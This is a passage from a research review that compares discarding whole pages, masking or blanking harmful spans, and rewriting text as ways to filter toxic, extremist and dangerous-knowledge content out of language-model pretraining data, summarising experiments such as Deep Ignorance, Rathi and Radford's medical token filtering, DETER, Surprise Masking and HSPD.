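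Sexual content accounts for most of the difference in toxic pages between Common Crawl and C4, falling from 2.2% to 0.5%. Hateful and violent pages make up a slightly larger share of C4 and FineWeb than of the raw crawl, probably because the filters remove many shopping and pornography pages and leave a greater proportion of news and opinion. In FineWeb, neutral pages about hate and violence outnumber pages that promote them by about 12 to one. A page filter that can't distinguish between the two would discard many pages of journalism and history for each page of propaganda it removed.

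These percentages depend heavily on definitions and methods. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021), an early audit, found explicit and abusive content in Common Crawl even after filtering. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) cites the audit's estimate that 2% to 6% of pages contain hate speech, at least ten times the share that Mendu and colleagues put in their toxic hate category. The audit counted pages that contain hate speech, a looser test than promoting it, which may explain part of the gap. The 2025 paper also notes that the audit covered only 1% of the crawl's files and that samples can miss rare clusters of toxic pages.

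Two experts labelled 491 pages for Mendu and colleagues with good agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect). The annotators who labelled Stormfront sentences for de Gibert and colleagues reached kappas of 0.61 to 0.63, a similar measure. This fits the premise that pages are easier to label, but the comparison is loose because the two groups had different training and were looking for different things. The Stormfront annotators could also see the whole post, and they asked to see earlier posts for 23% of the hateful sentences. People clearly judge a sentence better when they can see its context. But an annotator can read a whole page and then mark one sentence in it, so the need for context doesn't by itself justify discarding whole pages.

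Automatic labels are worse, and they are worst for extremism. On the experts' pages, the GPT-4o prompt had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 for toxic pages overall. For hate and violence, these fell to 0.73 and 0.61. Mendu and colleagues attribute the drop to pages that only report hateful statements.

GPT-4o is too expensive to run on a whole crawl, so the researchers used its labels to train HarmFormer, a small classifier that reads up to 1,024 tokens. Measured against further GPT-4o labels, HarmFormer has a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.88 for sexual content, but only 0.59 and 0.44 for hate and violence. It misses more than half of the hateful pages, and about two in five of the pages it flags as hateful are mistakes. Most of its false alarms are again reporting pages. Page labels are therefore not easy to get right for extremist material. The researchers leave training a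 language model on the filtered text to future work.

### Anthropic's experiment with weapons knowledge

Two other teams did train models on text after discarding whole pages from it. Both wanted to remove dangerous knowledge rather than extremist language, but the method is the same.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe work at Anthropic to filter harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They scored every document for harmfulness and discarded those above a threshold. They then trained one model on the remaining text and another on unfiltered text for comparison. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples.

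The researchers had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they generated some. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmless science questions and a version without safety training answer harmful ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of what counts as harmful, was also the best classifier on these documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94 and used little enough compute to run on every document.

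The researchers then used the two in sequence. This did not reduce the trained model's harmful knowledge, and its score on the harmful questions rose slightly. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic ones. Any high accuracy figure for a page classifier could therefore be misleading, since developers rarely have a large, expertly labelled sample of real pages.

Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy (2.9 of 8.7 points). Performance on general knowledge, science, code and prose did not drop significantly at the chosen threshold. Some thresholds improved mathematics results and others worsened them.

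Discarding whole pages had a modest effect, removing a third of the model's above-chance score. Some of the rest may come from harmful pages that the classifier missed, and some from ordinary chemistry and biology, which the researchers wanted to keep.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, got a larger effect with a coarser filter. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. For safety, they worked with a proxy set of research topics close to the dangerous ones but harmless to publish.

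The pipeline has two stages. The first checks each page against a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers on the target topics. Pages with fewer than two of these terms pass immediately, as 91.6% of pages in the main training set did. In the second stage, a small classifier reads each remaining page in chunks and discards the whole page if any chunk scores above a very low threshold, much as C4 discards a page for a single listed word.

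The "strong" filter skips the classifier and discards every page the blocklist catches. It removed 8.42% of the pages in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage, which uses higher-quality text. The "weak" filter does the same in the main stage but adds the classifier in the final one, where it removed 4.96%.

| Filter | Target knowledge, multiple choice (%) | Target knowledge, answers scored separately (%) | General knowledge, MMLU (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
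|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 56.05 |
| Weak | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 57.88 |
| Strong | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 55.53 |

When a model is shown all the answers together, it can sometimes guess the right one from the wording. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of the test, so they removed the most guessable questions and also scored each answer separately. With answers scored separately, the filtered models were close to chance. The strong filter lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, by about 1.7 points, and the weak filter hardly lowered them. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test of predicting the last word of a passage, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model.

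The knowledge gap was also fairly durable. The researchers trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of papers on the target topics, and these models still had less knowledge of the topics than the unfiltered model did after the same training. Refusal training and similar methods, by contrast, leave the knowledge in the model, and a short round of further training can often recover it.

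But the filter does not stop a model from using text supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, reports that they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model that can search the web could find such a text itself. Similarly, a model that never saw the party's leaflet in training could still summarise or imitate it if a user pasted it in.

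The success of page filtering with biology may not carry over to extremism. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which only a few pages supply, but works poorly for tendencies such as toxicity, which don't depend on particular facts. An extremist page can teach a model both. A page filter might keep out the details of a conspiracy theory, which are precise knowledge, but a model could still learn contempt for a group of people from many milder pages.

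### Cost and replacement

*Deep Ignorance* gives the best figures on how much computation filtering takes. Most pages never reached the classifier, and the most thorough version of the pipeline, including the work of building the classifier, added 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

This shows that page filtering takes little compute, but not that it takes less than span filtering. Dolma's developers scored every sentence with small classifiers, so span filtering can be light on compute too. Any classifier that takes in the whole page has to process all its tokens, whether it then deletes pages or spans. The extra work in span filtering is probably getting good labels for the spans. The page filters that use the least compute also make the most mistakes. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the target documents, but 56%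 of the documents it flagged were not targets.

Whether those mistakes matter depends on how easily a developer can replace the lost text. Chen and colleagues drew more pages from a larger pool. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass over their text, to reach the same number of tokens. EleutherAI was surprised that removing around 10% of the data did so little damage, and concludes that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

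That conclusion fits the benchmarks, which mostly test common knowledge and reasoning and have no questions about a mill town in the 1930s. A thousand tokens of recipes can make up for the history article's missing tokens, but they won't teach the model who printed the leaflet. O'Brien and colleagues evidently saw a version of this problem. In the final stage of their weak filter, they filled the gaps with pages that the blocklist had caught but the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. Someone filtering extremist pages could similarly add more history and journalism about extremism, provided that the classifier can recognise it, which HarmFormer's results suggest is the difficult part.

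### Pages with holes

The remaining premise is that a page with a passage missing may teach a model something false. For example, Dolma's filter deletes the leaflet's insult but keeps its polite demand. Discarding the whole article avoids this particular distortion. RefinedWeb and FLUX discard heavily cut pages because of a related concern about quality.

There are two good objections to discarding whole pages. First, a developer can neutralise a passage without joining the text on either side of it, by masking the loss on the passage or replacing it with a placeholder. Second, discarding pages distorts the collection as a whole. If a filter removes every article that quotes a political party, the model may learn about the party's picnics from its recruitment page and nothing about its threats.

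Neither Anthropic's experiment nor *Deep Ignorance* can show whether page filtering works better than span filtering, because neither team trained a model on the same pages with only the harmful passages removed. The material they targeted also suits page filtering unusually well. A research paper on a dangerous virus is about that virus throughout, so it is more like the party's own website than the history article, and saving the rest of the page would gain little. Rathi and Radford did compare page and token filters directly, on medical knowledge.

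## The case for removing only the harmful span

The case for cutting spans instead of discarding pages is strongest if harmful text is spread thinly over many good pages.

Rathi and Radford measured how medical text is spread across pages in FineWeb-Edu. About 23% of pages had no medical tokens, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The remaining pages, roughly 40%, had some medical tokens, but no more than a tenth. Discarding one of these pages removes at least nine other tokens for every medical one, while keeping it leaves some medical text in the training data.

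It is less clear how toxic text is distributed across pages. GPT-4o mini labelled a sample of 20,000 FineWeb pages line by line and marked 2,433 lines as offensive. Those lines could be spread over as many as 12% of the pages, one to a page, or concentrated on a few hundred. Span filtering would save a lot of good text in the first case but very little in the second.

### Medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

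Rathi and Radford wanted to know whether a developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Small models fail most tests of dangerous knowledge even without filtering, so the researchers targeted medicine instead, a harmless domain that small models can partly learn. They defined medicine to include symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, drugs, human physiology, viruses and disease, but not psychology, public health, pregnancy or non-medical genetics. Biology is the closest domain they wanted to keep, and the hardest to preserve because it shares so much vocabulary with medicine.

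The models were trained on FineWeb-Edu and ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At each size, a model trained on unfiltered data was compared with models trained using page-level filtering, loss masking and placeholder removal.

### Labelling single tokens

Training a token filter requires labelled tokens, and hardly any exist. Labelling millions of words by hand would be very slow, so Rathi and Radford took the labels from the internal activity of an existing model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject.

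1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short description of what each feature responds to, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the description was medical. After dropping unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical features.
2. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly (four standard deviations above their average).
3. They then looked at the tokens next to each labelled one. If a neighbour produced any positive response in at least one medical feature, it became medical too. They repeated this step until no more labels changed.
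4. They trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels, because running the 9-billion-parameter model over a whole corpus would cost too much.

The second step requires two features because some are very broad. A feature for health in general also responds to plain biochemistry, while another responds only to research on one named drug. The third step turns keywords into spans. In "insert the catheter", only "catheter" is obviously medical, but the researchers wanted to catch the whole instruction.

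The classifier has to read in both directions. A language model that reads from left to right processes "the virus" before "infected the laptop", so it can't yet distinguish a computer virus from a biological one. Rathi and Radford trained one small model to read forwards and another to read backwards, then fitted a linear classifier to their joined representations of each token. A pair with 61 million parameters per model reached an F1 of 0.880 on web pages, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model about three times the pair's combined size. The final pair, with 224 million parameters per model, reached 0.894.

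Running this pair over every token adds little computation when the model being trained is large. By the usual rule of thumb, running a model takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes six. Labelling would then add about 8% to the computation for a 1.8-billion-parameter model and 0.2% for one with 70 billion. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model that O'Brien and colleagues used, it would add about 2%. Their page filter added less, 0.83%, mainly because most pages never reached their classifier.

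### Why the less accurate classifier makes the better filter

Rathi and Radford built their page classifier on the same pair of models, with page labels from Claude Sonnet 4. Its F1 was 0.941, compared with 0.894 for the token classifier. This fits the argument that pages are easier to label, but the two scores measure different things. The page classifier scores well if its labels match Sonnet's on whether a page is about medicine, whatever else the page contains.

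The page classifier flagged 18% of pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical, so its token-level precision was about 50%. Even with perfect recall, its token-level F1 would be at most 0.67. It can't reach perfect recall because many pages on other subjects contain a few medical tokens.

The token classifier's F1 score of 0.894 probably overstates how well it works on ordinary pages. That score is consistent with the reported 11% error rate only if about half of the tested tokens were medical, a far higher share than on ordinary pages. If 15% of tokens were medical and the classifier mislabeled 11% of medical and non-medical tokens alike, its precision would fall to about 59%. That is not much better than the page filter's 50%, although the token filter would still catch far more of the medical text on mixed pages. The models trained on the filtered text are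 a better test of the two filters than either F1 score.

### Loss masking and placeholder removal

Suppose the classifier marks "insert the catheter" as medical in the sentence "Ask the porter to insert the catheter before lunch". Loss masking gives the tokens in those three words a weight of 0 in the loss and all other tokens a weight of 1. The model doesn't learn to predict "catheter" from this sentence, but it does learn to predict "before" from "Ask the porter to insert the catheter".

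Placeholder removal changes what the model reads as well. It replaces the sequence x with a second sequence z, in which zⱼ is xⱼ if mⱼ is 1 and a special blank token if mⱼ is 0:

L = Σ mᵢ · (−log p(xᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁))

The model now learns to predict "before" from "Ask the porter to" and three blanks. The word "catheter" remains in its training text only where the classifier missed it. When a user later types the word, the model has had almost no training on it, either as a word to predict or as context for predicting other words.

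### How much medicine the models lost

Rathi and Radford varied the threshold so that the filter removed between 3% and 50% of tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, which they wanted to remove, token filtering did less damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep, and no threshold gave page filtering the better trade-off. This comparison matters more than the result at any single threshold, because a developer can make a page filter look gentle with a high threshold or thorough with a low one.

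The researchers express the damage as a compute slowdown. They estimate how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's loss on medical text, then divide the filtered model's computation by that amount. For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with placeholder removal and about 30-fold with page filtering. It grew with model size because filtered models gained less medical knowledge from extra computation than unfiltered ones did.

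If a developer increases training text in proportion to model size, computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown then leaves the 1.8-billion-parameter model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. A 30-fold slowdown leaves it about as good as an unfiltered model with 330 million.

Loss falls slowly as computation grows, so a modest difference in loss corresponds to a huge slowdown. If loss fell with the 0.05 power of computation, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown a loss 19% higher. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore doesn't mean that a model is 7,000 times worse at medicine, though the methods rank in the same order on either scale.

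Models trained with either level of filtering scored close to chance on two collections of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. The token-filtered models did worse than the page-filtered ones on MedQA-USMLE and on the medical part of MMLU. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on other sciences or non-scientific subjects. It matched page filtering on all these retained subjects.

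Multiple-choice scores can't fall much below chance, so Rathi and Radford also asked their largest models ordinary health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Token filtering cut the share of correct answers by a factor of 10 according to the paper's text, and by a factor of up to 20 according to a figure caption. The share of relevant and coherent answers fell to about a third. Page filtering also made the answers worse, but by less.

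In the sample answers, the page-filtered model correctly attributed botulism in adults to contaminated food but named the wrong germs. The model trained with loss masking attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the one trained with placeholder removal described a fault in cell division. When asked to tell a cold from Covid, all three mentioned temperature, and the placeholder model defined a cold as a lack of heat. The models kept the everyday meaning of "cold" and lost the medical one, which is what a good token filter should do to a word with two meanings. These are single answers from small models, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure it.

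Models whose developers begin masking 40% of the way through training lose about a tenth as much, by the compute measure, as models filtered from the start. A developer therefore can't save money by filtering only the last, higher-quality part of the training text.

Further training on medical text can restore the missing knowledge. Filtered models needed more of this retraining than models that had learned medicine and then gone through unlearning, a procedure that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Token filtering required more retraining than page filtering, and placeholder removal required more than loss masking.

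### Noisy and coarse labels

All of this depends on a fairly good classifier, and classifiers for hateful text are much worse than this one. The HarmFormer page classifier, for example, missed more than half of the pages promoting hate and violence. Rathi and Radford tested the effect of mistakes by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. If the classifier is right with probability a and the researchers flip a share r of its labels, the new error rate is

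e = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

When 89% of labels are correct, flipping one in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Even small increases like this made filtering much less effective, but once the error rate was high, further mistakes did little more harm.

Their remedy for a weak classifier is to lower its threshold until it catches nearly all the medical tokens, along with many others. This filter still removes a larger share of the medical text than of the rest, and a big enough model can learn the other subjects from what is left. In experiments with models of up to 521 million parameters, aggressive thresholds brought the models closer to knowing everything except medicine, but made them worse on all subjects at any given size. The remedy therefore suits a developer with computation and text to spare, and it loses part of the advantage of span filtering because the filter again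 removes a lot of good text.

Random label flips also do less harm than a real classifier's mistakes. A classifier that confuses quoting a threat with making one will misjudge the same kind of page every time, and more of the same text won't average out the error.

The experiments with coarse labels are more encouraging for anyone who wants to filter toxic text. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, gave each token the label of its sentence or document, and trained token classifiers on the result. These classifiers were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens than the one trained on token labels. Filtering with them still worked, although for the same loss of other abilities, the resulting models knew a little more medicine than models filtered with the token-label classifier, and this gap grew with model size.

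A token classifier can learn from coarse labels, such as one label for a whole page, because the errors in those labels are spread over many unrelated words. A medical page contains "the", "Tuesday" and "car park", but so do pages on every other subject, so the classifier learns that these words are weak evidence of medical content. Sentences and posts labelled for hate speech already exist, so a developer could train a token classifier on them without asking anyone to mark single words. The method would work less well for hateful sentences made entirely of common words.

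In a related test, a very small classifier labelled text to train a larger one. The larger classifier outperformed the small one when trained to classify tokens, but did worse than it when trained to classify pages. One likely reason is that a thousand-token page gives a token classifier a thousand labels and a page classifier only one, so the token classifier has far more examples to help it distinguish patterns from labelling mistakes.

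### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model without medical knowledge may still give medical advice, as the botulism answers show, when a developer would want it to decline. Several studies suggest that models trained on more toxic text are easier to correct later, so filtering may make refusal training harder.

Rathi and Radford tested this on their 1.8-billion-parameter models. They trained each model to refuse health questions in one sentence and answer everyday requests normally, then gave it new questions of both kinds. They repeated the training three times.

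| Model | New health questions | New everyday requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline refusal rate | Rarely refused |
| Placeholder removal | Refused about twice as often as the baseline | No notable increase in refusals |
| Loss masking | Refused slightly less often than the baseline | Rarely refused |
| Page-level filtering | Refused only slightly more often than everyday requests | Often refused |

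The page-filtered model had learned to refuse, but hardly distinguished between the two kinds of question. In a variant of the experiment, the models produced a single special token instead of a written refusal. The page-filtered model did better in this version, refusing few everyday requests and performing only slightly worse than the unfiltered model. The form of the refusal may partly explain its earlier failure. Placeholder removal performed best in both versions.

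Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models learn to separate words they were trained on from words they weren't. After placeholder removal, a question about an arterial thrombus contains many tokens the model has rarely seen, so it can easily learn to refuse when the words are unfamiliar. The page-filtered model has seen many of the same words on pages about other subjects, so the difference between familiar and unfamiliar words is less clear.

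One test used simple classifiers to identify kinds of text from the internal states of 61-million-parameter models. Classifiers using the filtered models separated medical from other text about as well as those using the unfiltered model. But those using the token-filtered models were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease than those using the unfiltered or page-filtered models, indicating that the token-filtered models represented all medical text in roughly the same way.

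A developer can therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but can't easily teach it to refuse questions about one branch of medicine while answering those about another. That would be a serious restriction for extremism, because most developers would like a model to explain what a fascist party demanded in the 1930s but refuse to write a leaflet for it, and both requests use the same vocabulary.

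### The page and token baselines in DETER

A second team, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) at EPFL in Switzerland, has since compared page and token filtering, also on medicine and FineWeb-Edu. Their paper, *DETER*, is mainly about another method, which adds training steps that push the model away from medical text. It includes the two kinds of filtering as baselines, so the comparison is a useful check by researchers with no particular stake in either.

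Their page filter discarded pages, starting with the most medical, until it had removed 20% of all tokens. They set it to miss as few medical pages as possible. On test pages, it removed 99% of the medical ones with a precision of 0.45, so more than half of what it discarded was not medical. Their token filter used placeholder removal on 15% of tokens, or 20% for the largest model.

The table gives the change in loss relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the correct answers to exam and health questions in the first three pairs of columns, and ordinary web pages in the last pair.

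| Parameters (millions) | Medicine, page | Medicine, token | Biology, page | Biology, token | General questions, page | General questions, token | General web pages, page | General web pages, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | +1.39 | +2.39 | +0.49 | +0.80 | +0.03 | +0.16 | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| 224 | +1.24 | +2.47 | +0.30 | +0.61 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| 521 | +1.37 | +2.61 | +0.40 | +0.72 | +0.01 | +0.12 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
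| 1,030 | +1.27 | +3.04 | +0.44 | +1.01 | +0.03 | +0.12 | −0.02 | +0.06 |

An increase of 3.04 means that the largest token-filtered model gave each token of a correct medical answer about one twentieth of the probability the unfiltered model gave it. The page-filtered model, with an increase of 1.27, gave each token a little over a quarter of the unfiltered model's probability.

At this size both filters removed 20% of tokens, and the page filter caught nearly every page about medicine. So the extra damage from token filtering probably comes from removing medical passages on pages about something else. This is good evidence that harmful text is scattered, at least when the harmful content is a body of knowledge.

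The biology results are less favorable to token filtering. For the largest models, biology loss rose about a third as much as medical loss under both filters (0.44 against 1.27 with page filtering, and 1.01 against 3.04 with token filtering), and the two filters' ratios are similarly close at the other three sizes. On these figures, token filtering looks stronger than page filtering but no more selective. However, Rathi and Radford's claim is about models with equal damage to medicine, and Glarou and Jaggi ran their page filter at only one strength. A page filter strong enough to raise medical loss by 3.04 might well have raised biology loss by more than 1.01, if discarding pages can raise medical loss that far at all.

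Token filtering also hurt performance on general text more than page filtering did, at every size. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers measured it. They tested on held-out web pages that the page filter would have kept. The page-filtered model had trained only on pages like these, which may be why it did slightly better than the model with no filter. The test leaves out the non-medical text on discarded pages, which a page filter removes along with the medical text. It also includes any stray medical words on the pages that pass, which the token-filtered model predicts badly by design.

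The general questions don't have this bias, and token filtering did worse on them too, by 0.05 to 0.13. One reason may be that all models processed the same number of tokens. A page filter replaces the pages it discards with others, while a fifth of the tokens the largest token-filtered model processed were blanks that taught it nothing. More training text would presumably close some of that gap. The differences are also small given that each model was trained only once. At 224 million parameters, for example, both filtered models beat the unfiltered one on the general questions, which filtering medical text shouldn't cause.

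Glarou and Jaggi agree with Rathi and Radford that token-filtered models take longer to relearn medicine than page-filtered ones, and that the difference grows with model size. But every model in their tests eventually relearned it.

### From medicine to toxic language

Medicine is a body of knowledge with its own vocabulary, so a model that has never seen "thrombus" or "catheter" in training can write little about either. Toxicity, by contrast, is mostly a way of using ordinary words. Suppose a leaflet told certain families to leave town by spring. If a filter replaced that sentence with a placeholder everywhere in the corpus, the model would still learn "families", "leave", "town" and "spring" from other pages, as well as how to give an order and set a deadline. It could combine these to write the threat.

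Rathi and Radford similarly note, in explaining their refusal results, that a model trained without toxic text has still been trained on the words that toxic text uses, so it can't detect toxicity from unfamiliar tokens. Refusing when tokens are unfamiliar, the rule that made refusal training easy for medicine, would fail for toxicity, except with slurs and a few other terms that rarely occur in harmless text.

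Their labelling method may also transfer badly to other domains. Gemma has hundreds of features for medical subjects, but the researchers warn that harder domains may lack varied enough features. They expect filtering to extend to traits such as a model's character, but present this as a hypothesis.

Some evidence that span filtering can suppress a manner of writing comes from computer code. Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, tested loss masking at OpenAI as a way to train on users' code without learning their private data. Their method needs no labels for the spans themselves. An existing public model reads the code, and the filter computes the average loss over each short window of tokens w:

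S(w) = (1/|w|) · Σ ℓⱼ, summed over the tokens j in w

The filter masks a window when S(w) exceeds a threshold, meaning that the public model assigns the window a low probability. Passwords and account numbers are close to random, so any model that hasn't seen them before gives them a low probability. For private values, the researchers used four-token windows and masked a token only if several overlapping windows exceeded the threshold. They then masked every other copy of the same string. They chose the threshold using a small labelled sample.

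In one experiment, researchers planted 100 invented private values in code, each in 100 examples, and trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on that code. They gave the model about three quarters of each value and let it guess the rest 128 times. The model recovered 66.3% of the values without masking and 2.3% with the strongest masking, and it was still about as good at the programming tasks. Masking the same number of tokens at random didn't help.

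A second experiment comes closer to toxicity. The researchers invented ten programmers, each with a harmless habit, such as putting semicolons between statements or adding unnecessary parentheses. A semicolon is a common token that the model must still use elsewhere. Masking reduced the share of tasks in which the model showed a programmer's habit from 23.6% to 1.3%, almost as low as the 1% from masking exactly the right tokens. So a span filter can suppress a habit made of common tokens if it finds where the habit appears.

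The comparison is limited because the model could already write conventional code before it was trained on the ten programmers' work, so masking only had to prevent a change. A model starting pretraining has not yet learned to write civilly. When Tyagi and colleagues repeated the test in pretraining, masking reduced the habits from 32% to between 4% and 8%, but only in a model with 124 million parameters. A semicolon is also easier to locate than contempt, which may run through a whole paragraph.

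Surprise would be a poor detector of toxic language, so a toxicity filter would need a trained classifier. A common insult is easy to predict after the first word or two, while the name of a loom part in the history article could be hard to predict for a model trained on little text about mills. Tyagi and colleagues say the main limit of their method is that it masks useful text that happens to be unfamiliar. The method was weak even at finding personal information in ordinary prose, with an F1 of 0.286 compared with 0.785 for a classifier trained for the task.

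A token classifier can use the rest of a page as context when judging a sentence. This could help with the party's recruitment page, with its picnic and hiking club, which looks like the hardest case for span filtering because no sentence on it is harmful alone. Rathi and Radford's classifier could read 1,024 tokens at a time, more than an average web page, and their experiment with document labels shows that a token classifier can learn from judgements about whole pages. A classifier trained on pages that experts had labelled as propaganda could in principle mark every token of the recruitment page for removal, but only the leaflet in the history article. To do so, it would have to recognise a page's purpose, which is harder than recognising its subject, and it could no longer treat "picnic" as harmless wherever it appears.

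## The case for rewriting or marking the span instead

A developer who discards the history article, or cuts the leaflet out of it, also removes information a model could learn from, such as what the party demanded and why the town was angry. A model also has to recognise propaganda when a user pastes some in, which may be hard if it has never been trained on any. On this view, the leaflet does harm only through its wording, or by teaching the model to write the same way. The developer can therefore reword the leaflet, or keep the words and mark them as propaganda.

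### Rewriting hateful statements

*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewriting pipeline called HSPD (Hierarchical Semantic-Preserving Detoxification). It uses two models with the same vocabulary. A base model with 3 billion parameters rewrites the text, and a smaller "toxic model", fine-tuned on hateful statements, shows which tokens to avoid.

1. A prompt asks the base model to rewrite a toxic statement in harmless words with the same meaning.
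2. Before each new token, the program compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token.
3. It picks out the tokens that the toxic model favours most relative to the base model, and lowers their scores.
4. The base model writes 18 versions this way, three at each of six levels of randomness.
5. The program scores every version for toxicity and for similarity to the original, and keeps the best one.

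The strength of the intervention depends on δ, the distance between the two models' probability distributions:

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

If the models agree, δ and α are both 0. If δ is 1, α is 0.41. The program suppresses a share α of the vocabulary, with a minimum of ten tokens and a maximum of half the vocabulary. For each of these tokens it computes

new score = base model's score − α × |toxic model's score|

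The final ranking gives equal weight to harmlessness and meaning:

0.5 × (1 − toxicity) + 0.5 × similarity

A version with a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.825, slightly higher than the 0.80 for a more faithful version with a toxicity of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.90.

Shao and colleagues tested HSPD on short hateful statements and fine-tuning, not on web pages and pretraining. They took statements from a public hate speech dataset, rewrote them, and fine-tuned existing models on 640 of the rewritten statements, each at most 256 tokens long. They gave the models hateful statements from another dataset, ToxiGen, and sampled 25 continuations of each. They scored the continuations with the Detoxify classifier instead of Perspective, so the TP and EMT figures aren't comparable with those from *RealToxicityPrompts*.

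| Version of GPT2-XL | TP | EMT | Perplexity of its output | Variety (distinct word pairs, relative to length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.54 | 0.54 | 17.5 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on UniDetox, an earlier synthetic dataset | 0.42 | 0.43 | 11.3 | 0.33 |
| Fine-tuned on texts rewritten with the prompt alone | 0.48 | 0.48 | 15.8 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuned on HSPD texts | 0.18 | 0.20 | 21.5 | 0.22 |

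HSPD cut toxicity probability (TP) from 0.54 to 0.18 and expected maximum toxicity (EMT) from 0.54 to 0.20. The starting points in the paper's abstract, 0.42 and 0.43, are the scores of the best earlier methods. TP also fell from 0.40 to 0.19 on statements about disabled people, a group that the rewritten texts didn't cover.

Asking a model to rewrite the statements achieved little by itself. Most of the improvement came from suppressing tokens, though the new formula for doing so may not be essential. With another model, LLaMA2-7B, an older and simpler form of suppression did slightly better than HSPD (a TP of 0.15 against 0.16, where lower is better).

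The fine-tuned GPT2-XL writes worse than the original. Its output is about half as varied, and its continuations are shorter. Some contain only an end marker, which can't be toxic, so part of the fall in TP may come from the model writing less.

The experiment also leaves open the main question about pretraining, which is whether rewriting toxic text works better than cutting it. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned on rewritten statements to correct a model that had already learned toxic language. They didn't pretrain one model on rewritten text and another on the same text with the toxic parts deleted.

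A rewrite that keeps a text's meaning can also keep its prejudice. In one of the rewritten texts in the paper, a shopkeeper still feels uneasy whenever a Black man enters the bookshop. The ranking formula makes this likely when the hostility is polite, because an unchanged copy of a text has a similarity of 1. A calmly worded demand with a toxicity of 0.1 therefore scores 0.95 without any changes, and few rewrites could score higher.

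### Editing the span or the whole sentence

HSPD rewrites a whole statement at a time. A developer who knows which words are toxic could have only those words changed, which should leave more of the original intact. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026) compared the two approaches on 60 English texts. Half came from a hate speech dataset in which people had marked the harmful words, and Park assembled the other half by hand. The same model wrote both rewrites of each text, and 31 people compared them without knowing which was which.

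| Texts | Most preferred the whole-sentence rewrite | Most preferred the span edit | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly harmful (30) | 13 | 14 | 3 |
| Mildly harmful (30) | 26 | 1 | 3 |

People who chose the span edit mostly said the whole-sentence rewrite changed too much or lost the meaning. People who chose the rewrite mostly said the span edit left harm behind or reduced the toxicity less. The large difference between strong and mild texts may arise because a strongly abusive sentence often contains a slur that a model can replace, while in a mildly offensive one the contempt is spread over the whole sentence. Park warns that nobody validated the division into strong and mild, so it isn't a rule for choosing a method.

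These preferences may not carry over to training data. The participants chose the more appropriate message, whereas someone editing a historical quotation would care more about accuracy. Scale is also a problem, because a developer with millions of rewrites would have to let a model judge them. Park tried two OpenAI models as judges on the same 60 pairs. Both preferred whole-sentence rewrites overall, but neither showed the difference between strong and mild texts that people did.

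### Safety Pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used rewritten text for pretraining. They rewrote whole pages, so their method still works at the page level but handles harmful pages differently. Two classifiers score each page from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and the method uses the higher score.

- Pages with a score of 0 stay as they are.
- For pages with scores of 1 to 3, a model with 8 billion parameters rewrites the text for schoolchildren, for example as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between parent and child.
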